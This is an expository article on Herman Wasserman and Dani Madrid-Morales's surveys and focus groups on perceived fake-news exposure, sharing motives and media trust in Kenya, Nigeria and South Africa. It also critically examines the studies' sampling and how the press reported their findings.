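# Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales's studies of fake news and media trust in Africa

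## The question in 2018 and how the survey was built

In 2018 the media scholars Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales surveyed internet users in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa about "fake news", or made-up news stories, and about trust in the media. They published the full results in *African Journalism Studies* in 2019, reporting that respondents had little trust in social media and thought they often saw false political news. Wasserman, then at the University of Cape Town and now at Stellenbosch University, has written books on South African tabloids and on media and conflict in Africa, and has edited *African Journalism Studies*, according to a profile by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Madrid-Morales, then at the University of Houston, worked as a journalist in Barcelona before studying how African audiences use Chinese media, according to the University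 of Sheffield, where Madrid-Morales now teaches.

### The terms

Misinformation is false or inaccurate information, whatever the intention of the person sharing it. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to mislead. The same story can be both, as when a campaign worker invents it to damage a rival and a voter who believes it forwards it to relatives as a warning.

The two researchers have not always distinguished between these terms. *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* (2021), which Madrid-Morales and Wasserman wrote with six co-authors, uses "misinformation" and "fake news" interchangeably for all kinds of made-up and inaccurate information. The abstract of their 2019 article, *An Exploratory Study of "Fake News" and Media Trust*, refers to "perceived exposure to disinformation", although the survey question asked about stories people thought were made up.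 Respondents may well have had jokes or satire in mind, so their answers are evidence about false news in general, not about deliberate deception.

The term "fake news" is even vaguer. *"Fake News" and Cyber-Propaganda in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Mare, Mabweazara and Moyo, 2020), a review of research on the region, describes how rival political camps give the phrase their own meanings and how authoritarian governments use it to justify restricting the press. In The Conversation, a website where academics present their research to the public, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales called the term controversial "because it's poorly defined" and pointed to Donald Trump's use of it to dismiss critics.

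Wasserman and Madrid-Morales kept the term "fake news" anyway because the debates under this loose label seemed to describe something that also happened outside the rich countries of the Global North. The phrase was also widely used. In the notes to their article, they cite Google's index of relative search interest, on which "fake news" rose from 3 in October 2016 to 77 in February 2017. They also counted 40 mentions in the programme of the 2018 conference of the International Communication Association, the largest in their field, up from three the year before.

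The survey measured perceived exposure and media trust. Perceived exposure is how often people say they encounter false news. It can differ a good deal from their actual exposure, because people do not count false stories they believe and do count accurate reports they wrongly dismiss. Media trust is how far respondents say they trust the media in general or a type of outlet. A low rating does not by itself show that the outlet is unreliable or that the respondent has stopped using it.

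### Research before the survey

Most earlier research on false news dealt with the United States and Europe, and Mare and colleagues argue that the definitions, theories and methods also came largely from the Global North. In 2023, the description of a project that Wasserman leads at Stellenbosch still gave this imbalance as a reason for new work. That description opens *Information Disorders in Africa*, a bibliography by Timcke, Orembo and Hlomani (2023).

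False news was not new to the three countries. Madrid-Morales and colleagues recount that during Kenya's 2007–2008 election crisis, people used text messages to spread ethnic hate speech, calls for violence and rumours of vote rigging. In South Africa, a conspiracy theory held that Nelson Mandela had died in 1985 and that an impostor had negotiated the end of apartheid. The British public relations firm Bell Pottinger also apologised to South Africa after critics accused it of stirring up racial tension to protect its clients, the politically connected Gupta family. Ponono (2020), in *Fake News, Alternative Facts, Fiction, Faction*, discusses this episode alongside an alleged plan by the ruling African National Congress to run a covert campaign against opposition parties in the 2016 local elections.

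Mare and colleagues trace state propaganda in Zimbabwe back to the colonial period and argue that in many African countries the state remained the main producer of false news after independence. Where officials own or pressure the press, people turn to other sources, and satire has long been one of them. Madrid-Morales and colleagues mention the Kenyan comedy programme *Redykulass* and the puppet show *XYZ*, and describe cartoons and jokes as a way to comment on power when ordinary journalism cannot.

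This history complicates any study of false news and trust. The usual worry in 2018 was that false stories make people distrust the media. Madrid-Morales and colleagues also allow for the possibility that people who already distrust a state broadcaster, perhaps with good reason, may turn to rumour because of that distrust. A survey that asks about exposure and trust at the same time can show that the two go together, but not which came first.

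Wasserman had already written about fake news in a 2017 article, "Fake news from Africa: Panics, politics and paradigms". As Ponono summarises it, the article treats the alarm over fake news partly as a moral panic, a surge of public anxiety that fed on older fears about digital media and democracy. On this view, mainstream journalists use the label to set apart outlets that break their norms, and politicians use it to dismiss opponents. Wasserman compared fake news with tabloids, which educated critics look down on but which offer readers something they don't find in the serious press. Wasserman concluded that scholars should study news, whether true or false, in the setting where people make and use it.

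The survey does not quite fit that rule. It put one set of questions, probably with American wording, to people in three very different media systems. A Kenyan who says that made-up political news is common may be thinking of a forwarded hoax or of a newspaper that favours the other side, and researchers cannot tell which from the answer. But a standard questionnaire allows comparison between countries, which is harder with a close study of a single setting.

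The BBC used the other approach in the same year. According to the trade news site Bizcommunity (2019), Santanu Chakrabarti, Claire Rooney and Minnie Kweon of BBC World Service Audiences compiled the research on Kenya and Nigeria with teams from the firms Flamingo and Synthesis. They wanted to understand ordinary citizens because earlier work had concentrated on the technology and on the people who create false stories. The Republic's *Africa's Misinformation Struggles* reports that the research involved in-depth interviews with 40 people and an analysis of 3,000 Facebook pages and interests, more than 2,000 messages and 8,000 news articles.

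The BBC team concluded that emotion outweighs reason when people share news and that many overrate their ability to spot a fake, according to the broadcaster's summary, *What we've learnt about fake news in Africa*. Madrid-Morales and colleagues draw three motives for sharing from the study. People wanted to be seen as well informed, and they felt a duty to warn others, even at the risk of being wrong. They also believed that information belongs to everyone and should be shared, and sometimes took a story's popularity as a sign that it was true. Forty interviews can reveal such reasons but cannot show how common each one is or how Kenyans and Nigerians differ from other people, and Wasserman and Madrid-Morales wanted quantitative data.

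### The questionnaire and the two waves

In The Conversation, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales listed three aims for the survey, which were to measure the prevalence of disinformation, to learn who people think is responsible for stopping fake news, and to understand how disinformation relates to media trust. A questionnaire can't achieve the first aim, because measuring prevalence requires collecting what people actually see and checking it. They measured perceived exposure, and they use that more exact term in the 2019 abstract.

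For several questions they turned to a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, so that they could set their results beside figures for the United States. Barthel, Mitchell and Holcomb (2016), in *Many Americans Believe Fake News Is Sowing Confusion*, print the full American questionnaire. These are the items that match the results Wasserman and Madrid-Morales later reported:

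| Subject | Wording in the survey by Barthel and colleagues | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived exposure | How often respondents come across "political news stories online that you think are almost completely MADE UP" | Often, sometimes, hardly ever, never |
| Sharing by mistake | Whether they had ever shared a political story online that they "later found out was made up" | Yes, no |
| Knowing sharing | Whether they had ever shared a political story online that they "thought AT THE TIME was made up" | Yes, no |
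| Responsibility | How much responsibility the public, the government and politicians, and social networking and search sites each have to stop made-up stories "from gaining attention" | A great deal, a fair amount, not much, none at all |

The questions on exposure and sharing did not use the phrase "fake news", so respondents did not have to decide what it meant.

The African questionnaire certainly included the question about knowingly sharing fake news in this form, because Madrid-Morales and colleagues quote it. For the other questions, we have only the researchers' statement that they reused Pew's, and at least one seems to have changed. When they report the answers about responsibility in The Conversation, they combine people who answered "a lot" with people who answered "a great deal", but the American questionnaire doesn't offer "a lot" as an answer.

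Respondents rated their trust in the media on a scale from 0 to 100, both overall and for types such as international, local and social media. These questions did not come from the 2016 American questionnaire, which has none on media trust. The comparison with the United States therefore covers exposure, sharing and responsibility, but not the link between exposure and trust, which was the study's third aim.

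Before the fieldwork, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales tested the questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They explain in a note that they had considered recruiting the survey's respondents there too, but the site had too few users in the three countries.

A first wave followed in 2018, with 755 respondents, and the researchers described its results in The Conversation that November. The 2019 article draws on two waves, with 1,847 respondents in total. If that total includes everyone from the first wave and counts nobody twice, the second wave added 1,092 people.

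The public accounts of the survey don't explain how the researchers found respondents after ruling out Mechanical Turk, or give the number of respondents in each country. These accounts are the abstract and notes, the researchers' article in The Conversation and the University of Houston's press release. An even split would give about 616 respondents per country over both waves and about 250 in the first, but the real split may have been far from even.

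These accounts also do not describe any weighting, in which researchers count some answers more heavily so that a sample matches the population on traits such as age or sex. The 2019 article cites technical work on post-stratification, a weighting method, so the researchers probably used some weighting, but the citation does not show which traits they used.

It is also unclear whether the second wave surveyed the same people as the first. If it did, the researchers could have tracked changes in individuals, but the total of 1,847 would count some people twice. Otherwise, any difference between the waves could simply be due to who answered.

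### What the sample can show

The survey used a non-probability sample, recruited online rather than drawn at random from the population. Random sampling gives every person a known chance of selection, which allows pollsters to calculate a margin of error for a national estimate. Without it, a larger sample does not help much, since even ten thousand students in Nairobi would be a poor guide to the views of farmers in Turkana.

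In The Conversation, the researchers wrote that they had tried to reach different parts of society, but that data collected online would lean towards the urban middle classes and away from rural and poorer people. The university's release, *'Fake news,' diminishing media trust and the role of social media* (2019), describes the respondents as highly educated people in urban, middle-class areas with access to social media. Such people probably see more political content online than their compatriots do, and had probably heard more about the fake news debate. Both would push perceived exposure above the national level, by an amount that nobody can work out from the survey. Weighting by age or education would reduce the problem but not remove it, because educated city dwellers who answer online surveys still could not stand in for those who never do.

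The survey can still show that many educated, connected people in these countries believe they regularly encounter false news, and whether those who report more of it also trust the media less. Such a link is more likely than a percentage to hold outside the sample, although it too might look different among people who get their news from village radio. The title of the 2019 article fairly describes the study as "exploratory".

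The American survey, by contrast, used telephone numbers that computers generated at random. Barthel and colleagues report interviews in English or Spanish with 1,002 adults between 1 and 4 December 2016, 500 on landlines and 502 on mobile phones. The researchers weighted the results to census figures for characteristics including gender, age, education, race, Hispanic origin and region, and gave a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points.

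The study compares a cross-section of American adults with well-educated, urban samples from three African countries. In the American data, people with household incomes of $75,000 or more were more likely than poorer people to say they often saw made-up political news. If the same is true in Nairobi or Lagos, part of the gap in perceived exposure comes from who answered the survey rather than which country they live in.

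The surveys also differed in method and timing. The Americans spoke to an interviewer, while the African respondents filled in a form on a screen. People tend to admit embarrassing things, such as knowingly sharing a false story, more readily on a screen, so the American figure for knowing sharing may be too low by comparison. The American interviews took place less than a month after the 2016 presidential election, before the steepest part of the rise in searches for "fake news". By 2018 people everywhere had heard far more about the subject and had a ready name for what they thought they were seeing.

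In both surveys, respondents may miss made-up stories or mistake true ones for false, and self-reports cannot show how often either happens. Barthel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A fairer comparison of Africans and Americans would have given the same online questionnaire to educated city dwellers in all four countries during the same weeks.

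## What the survey found and how it was read

Nearly all the Kenyans and Nigerians in the survey, and about three-quarters of the South Africans, said they regularly came across political news they thought was made up. Far fewer admitted sharing news they knew was made up, but the proportion in each country was higher than in the American poll. In the table, the full-sample figures come from the University of Houston's release, *'Fake news,' diminishing media trust and the role of social media*, and the first-wave figures come from the researchers' 2018 article in The Conversation.

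| Answer (%) | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | United States (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly see political news they think is made up (full sample) | 90 | 93 | 76 | 71 |
| Hardly ever or never see it (full sample) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Have shared a story they thought at the time was made up (full sample) | 29 | 18 | 25 | 14 |
| Have shared a story they thought at the time was made up (first wave) | about 25 | about 25 | about 20 | 14 |
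| Have shared a story they later found out was made up (first wave) | 38 | 28 | 35 | 16 |

### Perceived exposure

The gap between South Africans and Americans is only five points, and part of it may exist because the South African sample was highly educated. In *Distributed Discovery of News and Perceived Misinformation Exposure*, Chan, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) analyzed survey answers from 91,061 people in 46 countries. Educated people were more likely to say they had recently seen false political information, and interest in politics was even more strongly linked to saying so.

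However, the two South African figures for exposure add up to only 84%. If the remaining 16% skipped the question or did not know, then about nine in ten of the South Africans who answered reported regular exposure, and the gap with the United States is wider.

The Kenyan and Nigerian figures are 19 and 22 points above the American one, a gap that is harder to explain by the sample alone. Chan and colleagues also provide independent support for the Kenyan result. They used data from early 2021, when the polling firm YouGov asked internet users in 46 countries whether they had seen false or misleading information on various topics in the past week. For politics, 63.4% of Kenyans said yes, the highest share of any country. Denmark had the lowest, at 19.9%, and the overall figure was 43.1%. Kenya's share is well below the 90% in the earlier survey, but a question about a single week should get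 fewer positive answers than one about what people see often or sometimes.

The country a person lived in explained only 6 to 7% of the variation in these answers. Most of the differences were between people in the same country, and a ranking of national averages doesn't show them. Madrid-Morales's later article *Misinformation and digital inequalities*, listed by the University of Sheffield, compares how demographic groups encounter and engage with false information.

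Actual exposure to misinformation may be much lower than perceived exposure. Chan and colleagues cite American research which found that online misinformation reached fairly small audiences, although 54% of American internet users in a Reuters Institute survey thought they had seen some in the previous week. Chan and colleagues also found more perceived exposure in countries where more people share news on social media. South Africa and Nigeria had the highest rate of such sharing, at 56%. People there may see more false stories, or they may see more political content of every kind and think some of it is fake.

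### Knowing sharing and the two waves

In the first wave, about 25% of Nigerians and 20% of South Africans admitted knowingly sharing fake news. In the full sample, 18% of Nigerians and 25% of South Africans did. The second wave must have differed greatly from the first to change the totals this much.

A rough calculation shows how different. Suppose that each country supplied a third of the respondents in both waves, and that 1,092 of the 1,847 belonged to the second. The second-wave rate for each country is then:

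(1,847 × full-sample rate − 755 × first-wave rate) ÷ 1,092

Nigeria's implied rate in the second wave is (1,847 × 0.18 − 755 × 0.25) ÷ 1,092, or about 13%. The rate is about 28% for South Africa and 32% for Kenya. Nigeria's rate would have fallen by almost half between the waves, while the other two rose.

These are estimates, since "one in four" is rounded and the real split between countries may have been uneven. But if the researchers simply pooled the answers, the second-wave rate must have been below 18% in Nigeria and above 25% in South Africa, whatever the split. Chance probably doesn't explain the Nigerian drop. With about 250 Nigerians in one wave and 360 in the other, two random samples from the same population would usually differ by no more than 7 points, but these differed by about 12.

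The researchers may have reached different kinds of people in the second wave, or weighted the answers differently. Behaviour may also have changed. In *Professor finds ‘fake news’ wide-spread in sub-Saharan Africa*, an article in the University of Houston's student newspaper, The Daily Cougar, Madrid-Morales noted that Kenya and Nigeria had held elections shortly before and after the survey, and thought many people knowingly shared false stories to help their candidate. If so, sharing in Nigeria should have risen as the 2019 vote approached, so a fall in the second wave does not fit his account well unless the respondents had changed too.

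We therefore cannot tell from the survey whether Nigerians or South Africans are more likely to share stories they think are false. Kenya's top ranking looks more reliable, because it came first or joint first in both waves. Even the comparison between Nigeria and the United States is uncertain. A second-wave rate of 13% would be slightly below the American 14%, so Nigeria's higher overall rate could be due entirely to the first wave.

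The sharing figures don't measure how often people shared fake news, because the survey asked only whether they had *ever* done so. Someone who forwarded one hoax in 2015 gave the same answer as someone who forwards one every day. Yet the researchers wrote in The Conversation that Africans shared fake news "with a much higher frequency than Americans do". A higher figure for sharing by mistake could also partly reflect more corrections from friends or fact-checkers, since people can only admit to mistakes they have discovered.

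A later experiment, reported in Unfried and Priebe's *Who shares fake news on social media?* (2024), recorded what people did as well as what they said. In early 2023, the researchers used Facebook adverts to recruit 5,307 users in six African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Each participant read a false article about a vaccine causing infertility, said whether they would like to share it, and then had the chance to do so. Although 52.1% said they would share it, only 13.8% clicked the share button. To limit harm, the researchers had added several tedious steps before the button, which may have deterred some people.

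Of those who clicked, 37% later rated the article's accuracy at the middle of the scale or lower, which Unfried and Priebe counted as recognising it as false. By that measure, about 5% of all participants shared it deliberately, though some of them may have been unsure rather than convinced it was false. That figure covers one health story on one occasion, so it does not contradict a figure of 18 to 29% for ever having shared a political one. The experiment suggests that most sharing of false stories is accidental. Unfried and Priebe also found more actual sharing than similar American studies, which supports the direction of the 2018 comparison, though on a different subject.

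### How low was media trust?

In the first wave, respondents in all three countries trusted social media least. Nigerians and Kenyans trusted international media most, while South Africans preferred local media. Nigerians had the lowest overall trust. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that average ratings were "consistently below 50" out of 100, but did not make clear whether they meant Nigeria or all three countries. Wasserman and Madrid-Morales conclude in the abstract of the 2019 article that trust in social and national media is low.

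Without American figures on trust for comparison, "low" could mean below the middle of the scale, but not lower than elsewhere.

More recent surveys put trust in news in Nigeria and South Africa well above the international average. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys online news users in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report*. In the 2026 edition, 68% of Nigerian respondents trusted the news overall, the joint highest share, according to the institute's *Nigeria* page. The average across all markets was 37%. Nigerian trust had risen seven points in the previous edition, in which Adeyemo, who writes the Nigerian page, described a significant increase since 2021.

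Media trust in South Africa fell from 61% in 2022 to 50%, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026) page, and the country dropped from second to ninth in the ranking. Nigerians, the least trusting of the three groups in 2018, are now 18 points ahead of South Africans on this measure.

The samples don't easily explain the contrast with 2018. Like those in the earlier survey, the institute's respondents in both countries are English-speaking internet users who tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. In Nigeria and Kenya they are all aged 18 to 50. For such reasons, the Reuters Institute advises caution in comparing some markets on its *Country and market data* page, and Nigeria's first place may partly reflect who took part.

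The measures also differ. The *Digital News Report* gives the share of people who trust the news, whereas the 2018 figures were average ratings. If 60% of respondents rate the media 55 out of 100 and the other 40% rate it 30, most ratings are above the midpoint but the average is 45. Opinion may also have shifted, particularly in Nigeria. Both sets of results can be right, but together they make it hard to describe these audiences as unusually distrustful.

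Kenya's official Media Council interviewed people face to face, which avoids the bias towards internet users. Wanjala (2026) reports in *Survey*, an article in the newspaper The Star, that the council questioned 3,774 residents aged 15 and over in all 47 counties and found that trust in mainstream media had risen in the past year. Social media was the main news source for 39%. People evidently use social media a great deal for news even where they rate it the least trustworthy source, as they did in the 2018 survey.

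### Exposure and trust

Wasserman and Madrid-Morales first wrote in The Conversation that respondents who reported more exposure to false news trusted the media less, and that misinformation appeared to be contributing to the erosion of trust. In the abstract of their 2019 article, they report a significant relationship between exposure and trust only in South Africa. The university's release accompanied the 2019 article but repeated the earlier, general claim.

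Combining the three countries could produce a link between exposure to false news and lower trust in the media, even if some of the countries have no such link on their own. Nigerians reported the most exposure in the full sample and the least trust in the first wave. Combining them with respondents who reported less exposure and more trust would produce a negative correlation, even if Nigerians who saw more false news trusted the media as much as other Nigerians did.

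The link might also be easier to detect in South Africa because answers there varied more. Over 90% of Nigerians reported regular exposure, so researchers had few people with little exposure to compare them with. A link could still exist in Kenya or Nigeria even where the result is not significant. In South Africa, "significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the link could still be weak.

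Even a strong link between reported exposure to fake news and distrust of the media would not show which came first. Someone who already thinks journalists are corrupt will dismiss more of their stories as invented and so report more exposure. The two could also have a common cause. A South African who followed the Bell Pottinger scandal closely might have become both more alert to false stories and more suspicious of the press. Partisans who see hostile coverage everywhere might also report high exposure and low trust.

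Questioning the same people repeatedly helps researchers establish the order of events. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Lee and co-authors that did this and found evidence that media trust and perceived misinformation influence each other. People with less trust in the media perceived more misinformation, and that perception was followed by a further fall in trust in mainstream media. In Austria, another team found a negative link only among people who knew little about politics. Other causes can still affect both trust and perceived misinformation in such studies, and results from Austria may not apply in Johannesburg.

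If false stories drive distrust, removing them should help, but if distrust comes first, fact-checking a hoax will do little for a newspaper that readers see as a mouthpiece for the government. The Conversation article recommended that media organisations rebuild their relationships with audiences, which makes sense in either case.

People can also believe they see a lot of misinformation and still have high trust in the media, as in Nigeria. Adeyemo suggests that Nigerians may trust leading independent outlets partly because of the problems with misinformation and press freedom. More trust does not always protect people against misinformation. In the vaccine experiment by Unfried and Priebe, people with more trust in institutions, including traditional media, were less likely to recognise the article as false and more likely to share it by accident.

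### Who should stop false news

More than two-thirds of first-wave respondents in each country said that members of the public have a lot or a great deal of responsibility for stopping misinformation. Social media companies came next and the government last.

Respondents who hold "the public" responsible may be thinking mainly of other people. Mudavadi and Zhang (2026), in *Others Are More Impacted by “Fake News”!*, surveyed 883 Kenyans online and found that they thought fake news affected others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Respondents who saw a larger difference between the effect on others and on themselves tended to support censorship more, and the strength of this link depended on how widespread they thought fake news was in Kenya.

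Perceived exposure can therefore matter politically even if it is a poor guide to actual exposure. In the university's release, Madrid-Morales warned that governments were already using fake news on social media as an excuse to restrict the media. The 2018 respondents gave governments the least responsibility for dealing with the problem, but that does not mean they would oppose new restrictions.

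### How journalists and scholars used the findings

Several outlets reported perceptions as facts. Quartz republished the researchers' article and told readers in the headline that Africa's fake news problem was worse than America's. Nieman Lab also republished it, as *New data suggests African audiences see significantly more misinformation than Americans do* (2018), again leaving the word "perceive" out of the title. Below the title, the editors wrote that "more than a quarter" of Kenyans and Nigerians had knowingly shared made-up stories, but the figure in the article was "one-in-four". The Nigerian figure later came to 18% in the full sample.

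The researchers were partly responsible for this. When they gave the figures, they carefully wrote that people "perceive" regular exposure, but a few lines earlier they had written that African audiences "experience a high degree of exposure to misinformation" and often knowingly spread it. An editor looking for a headline would naturally choose the stronger sentence.

The Daily Cougar went much further, reporting that people in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely to believe fake news, which the survey did not test. A photo caption claimed that they were more likely to share fake news than factual news, but the questionnaire items on sharing covered only made-up stories, so the survey could not support that comparison. The newspaper also applied the Nigerian figure of 93% to all three countries. It wrote of growing distrust in American news outlets, although Madrid-Morales had been talking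 about American social media platforms, and Kenyans and Nigerians in the first wave had trusted international media more than any other kind. A blog post, *New Research Explores Our Perceptions Of Fake News*, still described the findings as perceptions but changed "fairly regular" exposure to daily exposure.

Scholars have made similar mistakes. Chan and colleagues cite the 2019 article for the claim that misinformation is "rife in some African countries", though their paper later distinguishes carefully between perceived and actual misinformation. *Designing Indicators to Combat Fake Media* (2020), a study of how people judge video and other media, is more accurate. It says participants had little trust in the media and "believed they received a high amount of misinformation". However, it mentions only Kenya and Nigeria, leaving out South Africa, the one country for which the 2019 article's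 abstract reports a significant link between low media trust and perceived exposure to misinformation.

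## Why people share stories they doubt

In the 2018 survey, between 18% and 29% of respondents in each country admitted having shared a political story they thought was made up. The survey had no question about motives, so these respondents could have included a campaigner spreading a lie, a daughter warning her parents just in case, or a student forwarding a joke. Wasserman and Madrid-Morales later asked about reasons, first in focus groups and then in an online survey during the COVID-19 pandemic.

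### Focus groups in six countries

Between August 2019 and January 2020, Madrid-Morales and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Each country had one group of undergraduates and one of graduate students. The moderators recruited through students in their own classes and told participants only that they would discuss news consumption. More than two-thirds studied social sciences, so they had probably thought about the media more than most people their age.

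The students first saw a tweet claiming that China was producing plastic rice and a Facebook post about harmful radiation from mobile phones. Both copied real hoaxes from a database kept by Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation. Each group then read a false story about a divisive politician in its own country. The researchers chose political stories with visible flaws, such as outlandish claims, thin sourcing or no clear author. The Kenyan story came from a defunct blog and named the politician Raila Odinga as Africa's person of the year.

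Most students dismissed the rice story. Some thought it might be true because the tweet's author had a blue check, although the check showed only that the platform had verified the account. Others looked at the number of followers and likes, the writing style or the punctuation. In the political story, students noticed the odd layout and poor editing, and some said they had not seen the news in mainstream media. Students in Zambia and Zimbabwe relied less on these cues.

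Students sometimes shared stories they doubted. In Zambia, one undergraduate wanted to check the BBC or Al Jazeera for the rice story before sharing it, but another objected that people could die in the meantime, and said, "If it's not true, it will harm no one." Kenyans gave similar reasons for passing on reports of terrorism, and Nigerians for passing on news of xenophobic attacks in South Africa. The researchers call this a sense of civic duty combined with a "just in case" attitude.

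The argument holds only if false warnings are harmless, and often they aren't. A parent who hears that a vaccine causes infertility may refuse to have a child vaccinated, and a false report of attacks on Nigerians could provoke revenge.

Few students wanted to share the political story, and most said they had no interest in politics. Those who would share it wanted to support their own side, start a debate or make fun of a politician. "As long as it's a joke, I don't need to verify," said a graduate student in Zimbabwe. Madrid-Morales and colleagues connect such jokes to Africa's long tradition of political satire. But the next person who receives the story may not know that it began as a joke.

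Nobody mentioned wanting to create chaos, a motive earlier research had found for sharing hostile rumours in Denmark and the United States. But people might not admit to that in front of other students and a moderator.

The groups also differed by country. Kenyans and South Africans seemed the least interested in politics and the least willing to share the political story, while Ghanaians, Nigerians and Zambians were more willing. In Zimbabwe, some students feared that the authorities were monitoring WhatsApp, and others did not want to lose their reputation as a reliable source of news. The researchers link these differences to each country's political culture and media system. Press freedom alone cannot explain them, because Ghana had the best press freedom score of the six countries, yet its students were among the more willing to share.

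In the 2018 survey, more Kenyans and South Africans than Nigerians admitted to knowingly sharing fake news, roughly the opposite of what the focus groups suggest. The focus groups cannot show which population shares more, because there were only two per country and the political story they discussed differed by country.

The link with political engagement has more support. Ahmed, Madrid-Morales and Tully (2022), in *Online Political Engagement, Cognitive Skills, and Engagement with Misinformation*, analysed a 2019 online survey of 901 people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. People who were more politically active online reported both seeing and sharing more misinformation. The link with sharing was stronger among people who enjoy effortful thinking less than others do (a low "need for cognition"). These are self-reports, so politically active people may simply be more alert to false stories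 and more aware of having shared them.

The students named private outlets they relied on, such as the Nation in Kenya, the Mail & Guardian in South Africa and Channels TV in Nigeria, and described international broadcasters such as the BBC as trustworthy. Trust ratings in the 2018 survey were low, but the survey asked about the media in general and about broad types of outlet. Someone who relies on Channels TV could still give "the media" 40 out of 100 because the term also covers outlets that person dislikes. The students may also have wanted to sound like serious news readers in front of a lecturer. The focus groups don't show that the survey was wrong, but they suggest that a low rating can come from people who trust some outlets and not others.

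### Hoaxes about COVID-19 and China

To find out how common different motives were, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales surveyed a larger sample of 970 Kenyans and 991 South Africans online in April 2020. They report the results in *What motivated the sharing of disinformation about China and Covid-19?* (2024). They set quotas for age, gender and region, and weighted the answers by age and gender, but the sample represents only people with regular internet access. In the title, "disinformation" means any false information that could cause harm, whatever the intention behind it.

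Each respondent saw two of four real hoaxes, chosen at random, and rated their accuracy from 0 (very inaccurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows the percentage who thought each post was somewhat or very accurate, and how often people who would share it gave two of the main reasons for sharing.

| Hoax | Thought it accurate: Kenya / South Africa (%) | Reasons that were "to make a statement": Kenya / South Africa (%) | Reasons that were a "duty to warn": Kenya / South Africa (%) |
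|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a street fight between Kenyan and Chinese couples in Wuhan | 42.1 / 29.2 | 31.4 / 25.9 | 13.8 / 11.8 |
| Chinese vaccines arriving in Burundi | 30.6 / 20.8 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 22.9 / 18.1 |
| 5G phone towers linked to the outbreak | 30.9 / 21.7 | 12.4 / 13.6 | 4.6 / 4.7 |
| Arrest of a Chinese scientist who "created" the virus | 13.7 / 9.3 | 13.0 / 13.7 | 16.6 / 15.2 |

Kenyans gave the posts a mean accuracy rating of 1.55 and South Africans gave them 1.39, both below the scale's midpoint of 2. Yet over 45% of Kenyans and about 32% of South Africans said they would be likely or very likely to share the posts. These figures appear to be averages across four possible audiences, so the proportion willing to share with at least one of them could be much higher. Kenyans were most willing to share with friends (54%) and least willing to share with their community or church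 (35%). The corresponding figures in South Africa were 38% and 24%.

Some people were willing to share posts that they did not rate as accurate. Low average ratings alone do not prove this, since the willing sharers might all have been believers, but there were too few believers to account for all the sharing. On average across the four posts, about 29% of Kenyans and 20% of South Africans thought a post was accurate. Even if all of them would have shared it, at least about 16 percentage points of the Kenyan sharing figure and 12 of the South African one came from people who did not rate the post as accurate. Some of these people chose the midpoint of the accuracy scale, so they may have been undecided.

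People could also reject a hoax while accepting the idea behind it. More than half of the Kenyans agreed that the virus was engineered in a laboratory, but only 13.7% believed the post from an obscure outlet called MOB TV about the scientist's arrest.

### The reasons people gave

Respondents who said they would share a post explained why in their own words, separately for each audience. Two coders sorted 4,917 explanations into 14 motives. About 24% of the explanations were about informing others, 18% about making a statement, 16.8% about starting a discussion and 15.3% about a duty to warn. Another 5.3% were about asking others to help check the post, and 2.6% about warning them that it was fake. The percentages are of explanations, so a person willing to share with several audiences could be counted several times.

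Respondents gave the most political reasons for sharing the post about Wuhan. They wanted to protest against the treatment of Africans in China, and some said they would share the post even though they were unsure it was accurate. The timing fits, because Africans in Guangzhou, China, had faced discrimination in the weeks before the survey. A fake video can seem worth sharing when it illustrates something people know has happened elsewhere.

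The duty to warn was most common for the vaccine post, as the focus groups would suggest, but rare for the 5G post, which was also about health. Statements that people would share "just in case" did not exceed 5% for any post in either country. The researchers write that this motive was most common for the 5G post, but their table shows that it was more common for the arrest post.

Wasserman and Madrid-Morales also identified a motive they had not found in earlier research, which they call "connecting and caring". Some people would share a post because they cared about the recipient, wanted to pray together or hoped to strengthen a relationship. The researchers report this motive in around 9% of statements, though their breakdown by post and country suggests a slightly lower figure. They relate the motive to *ubuntu*, an ethic in which people gain dignity through community and solidarity.

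That explanation is plausible but untested. The survey had no comparison group outside Africa. The researchers' earlier article also cites work in Singapore that described sharing fake news as a sign of trust and fellow feeling. Kenyans gave this reason about twice as often as South Africans, although both countries are supposed to share the ethic.

In this survey, "just for fun" made up no more than 5.4% of the reasons for sharing any post in either country, although Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2021) had written in *Social media users in South Africa and Kenya trust science* that many respondents would share misinformation for fun or entertainment. None of the hoaxes was about a local politician, and a pandemic gave people less to joke about, so the low figure does not rule out humour as a major reason for sharing political stories.

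The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor is related to an outcome while holding the others constant, to see who gave which reasons. Perceived accuracy was the strongest predictor. The more accurate people thought the posts were, the more often they mentioned a duty to warn, informing others or making a statement. Those who thought the posts were less accurate were more likely to mention starting a discussion or warning that a post was fake. Attitudes towards China had no consistent effect.

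Belief therefore matters a great deal, even though some people share stories they don't believe. But the models explain only 4 to 9% of the variation in how often respondents gave each reason for sharing. The questionnaire did not measure most of what leads one person to share a story to warn relatives and another to share it to start an argument.

### What people say and what they do

Both studies asked people what they would do. In the Facebook experiment by Unfried and Priebe, only about one participant clicked the share button for every four who said they would share the false vaccine article. Even those who clicked may not have posted it, because the button took them from the survey to Facebook, where they could presumably still change their minds.

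The Kenyan and South African figures for COVID-19 hoaxes could be similarly inflated, but we can't divide them by four, because Unfried and Priebe asked about posting on Facebook and required several steps to do it. Forwarding a message to one friend on WhatsApp is quicker and more private.

Asking people whether they would share a story can also give a misleading picture of who does. Among people who believed the vaccine article, those who were younger, less educated or more trusting of institutions were especially likely to say they would share it and then not do so. People aged 50 or over were 12 percentage points more likely to click than those under 30, although older participants were better at recognising misinformation. Students in the focus groups had also accused older relatives of spreading false stories. The experiment supports this, but not the students' explanation that their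 relatives could not tell what was true.

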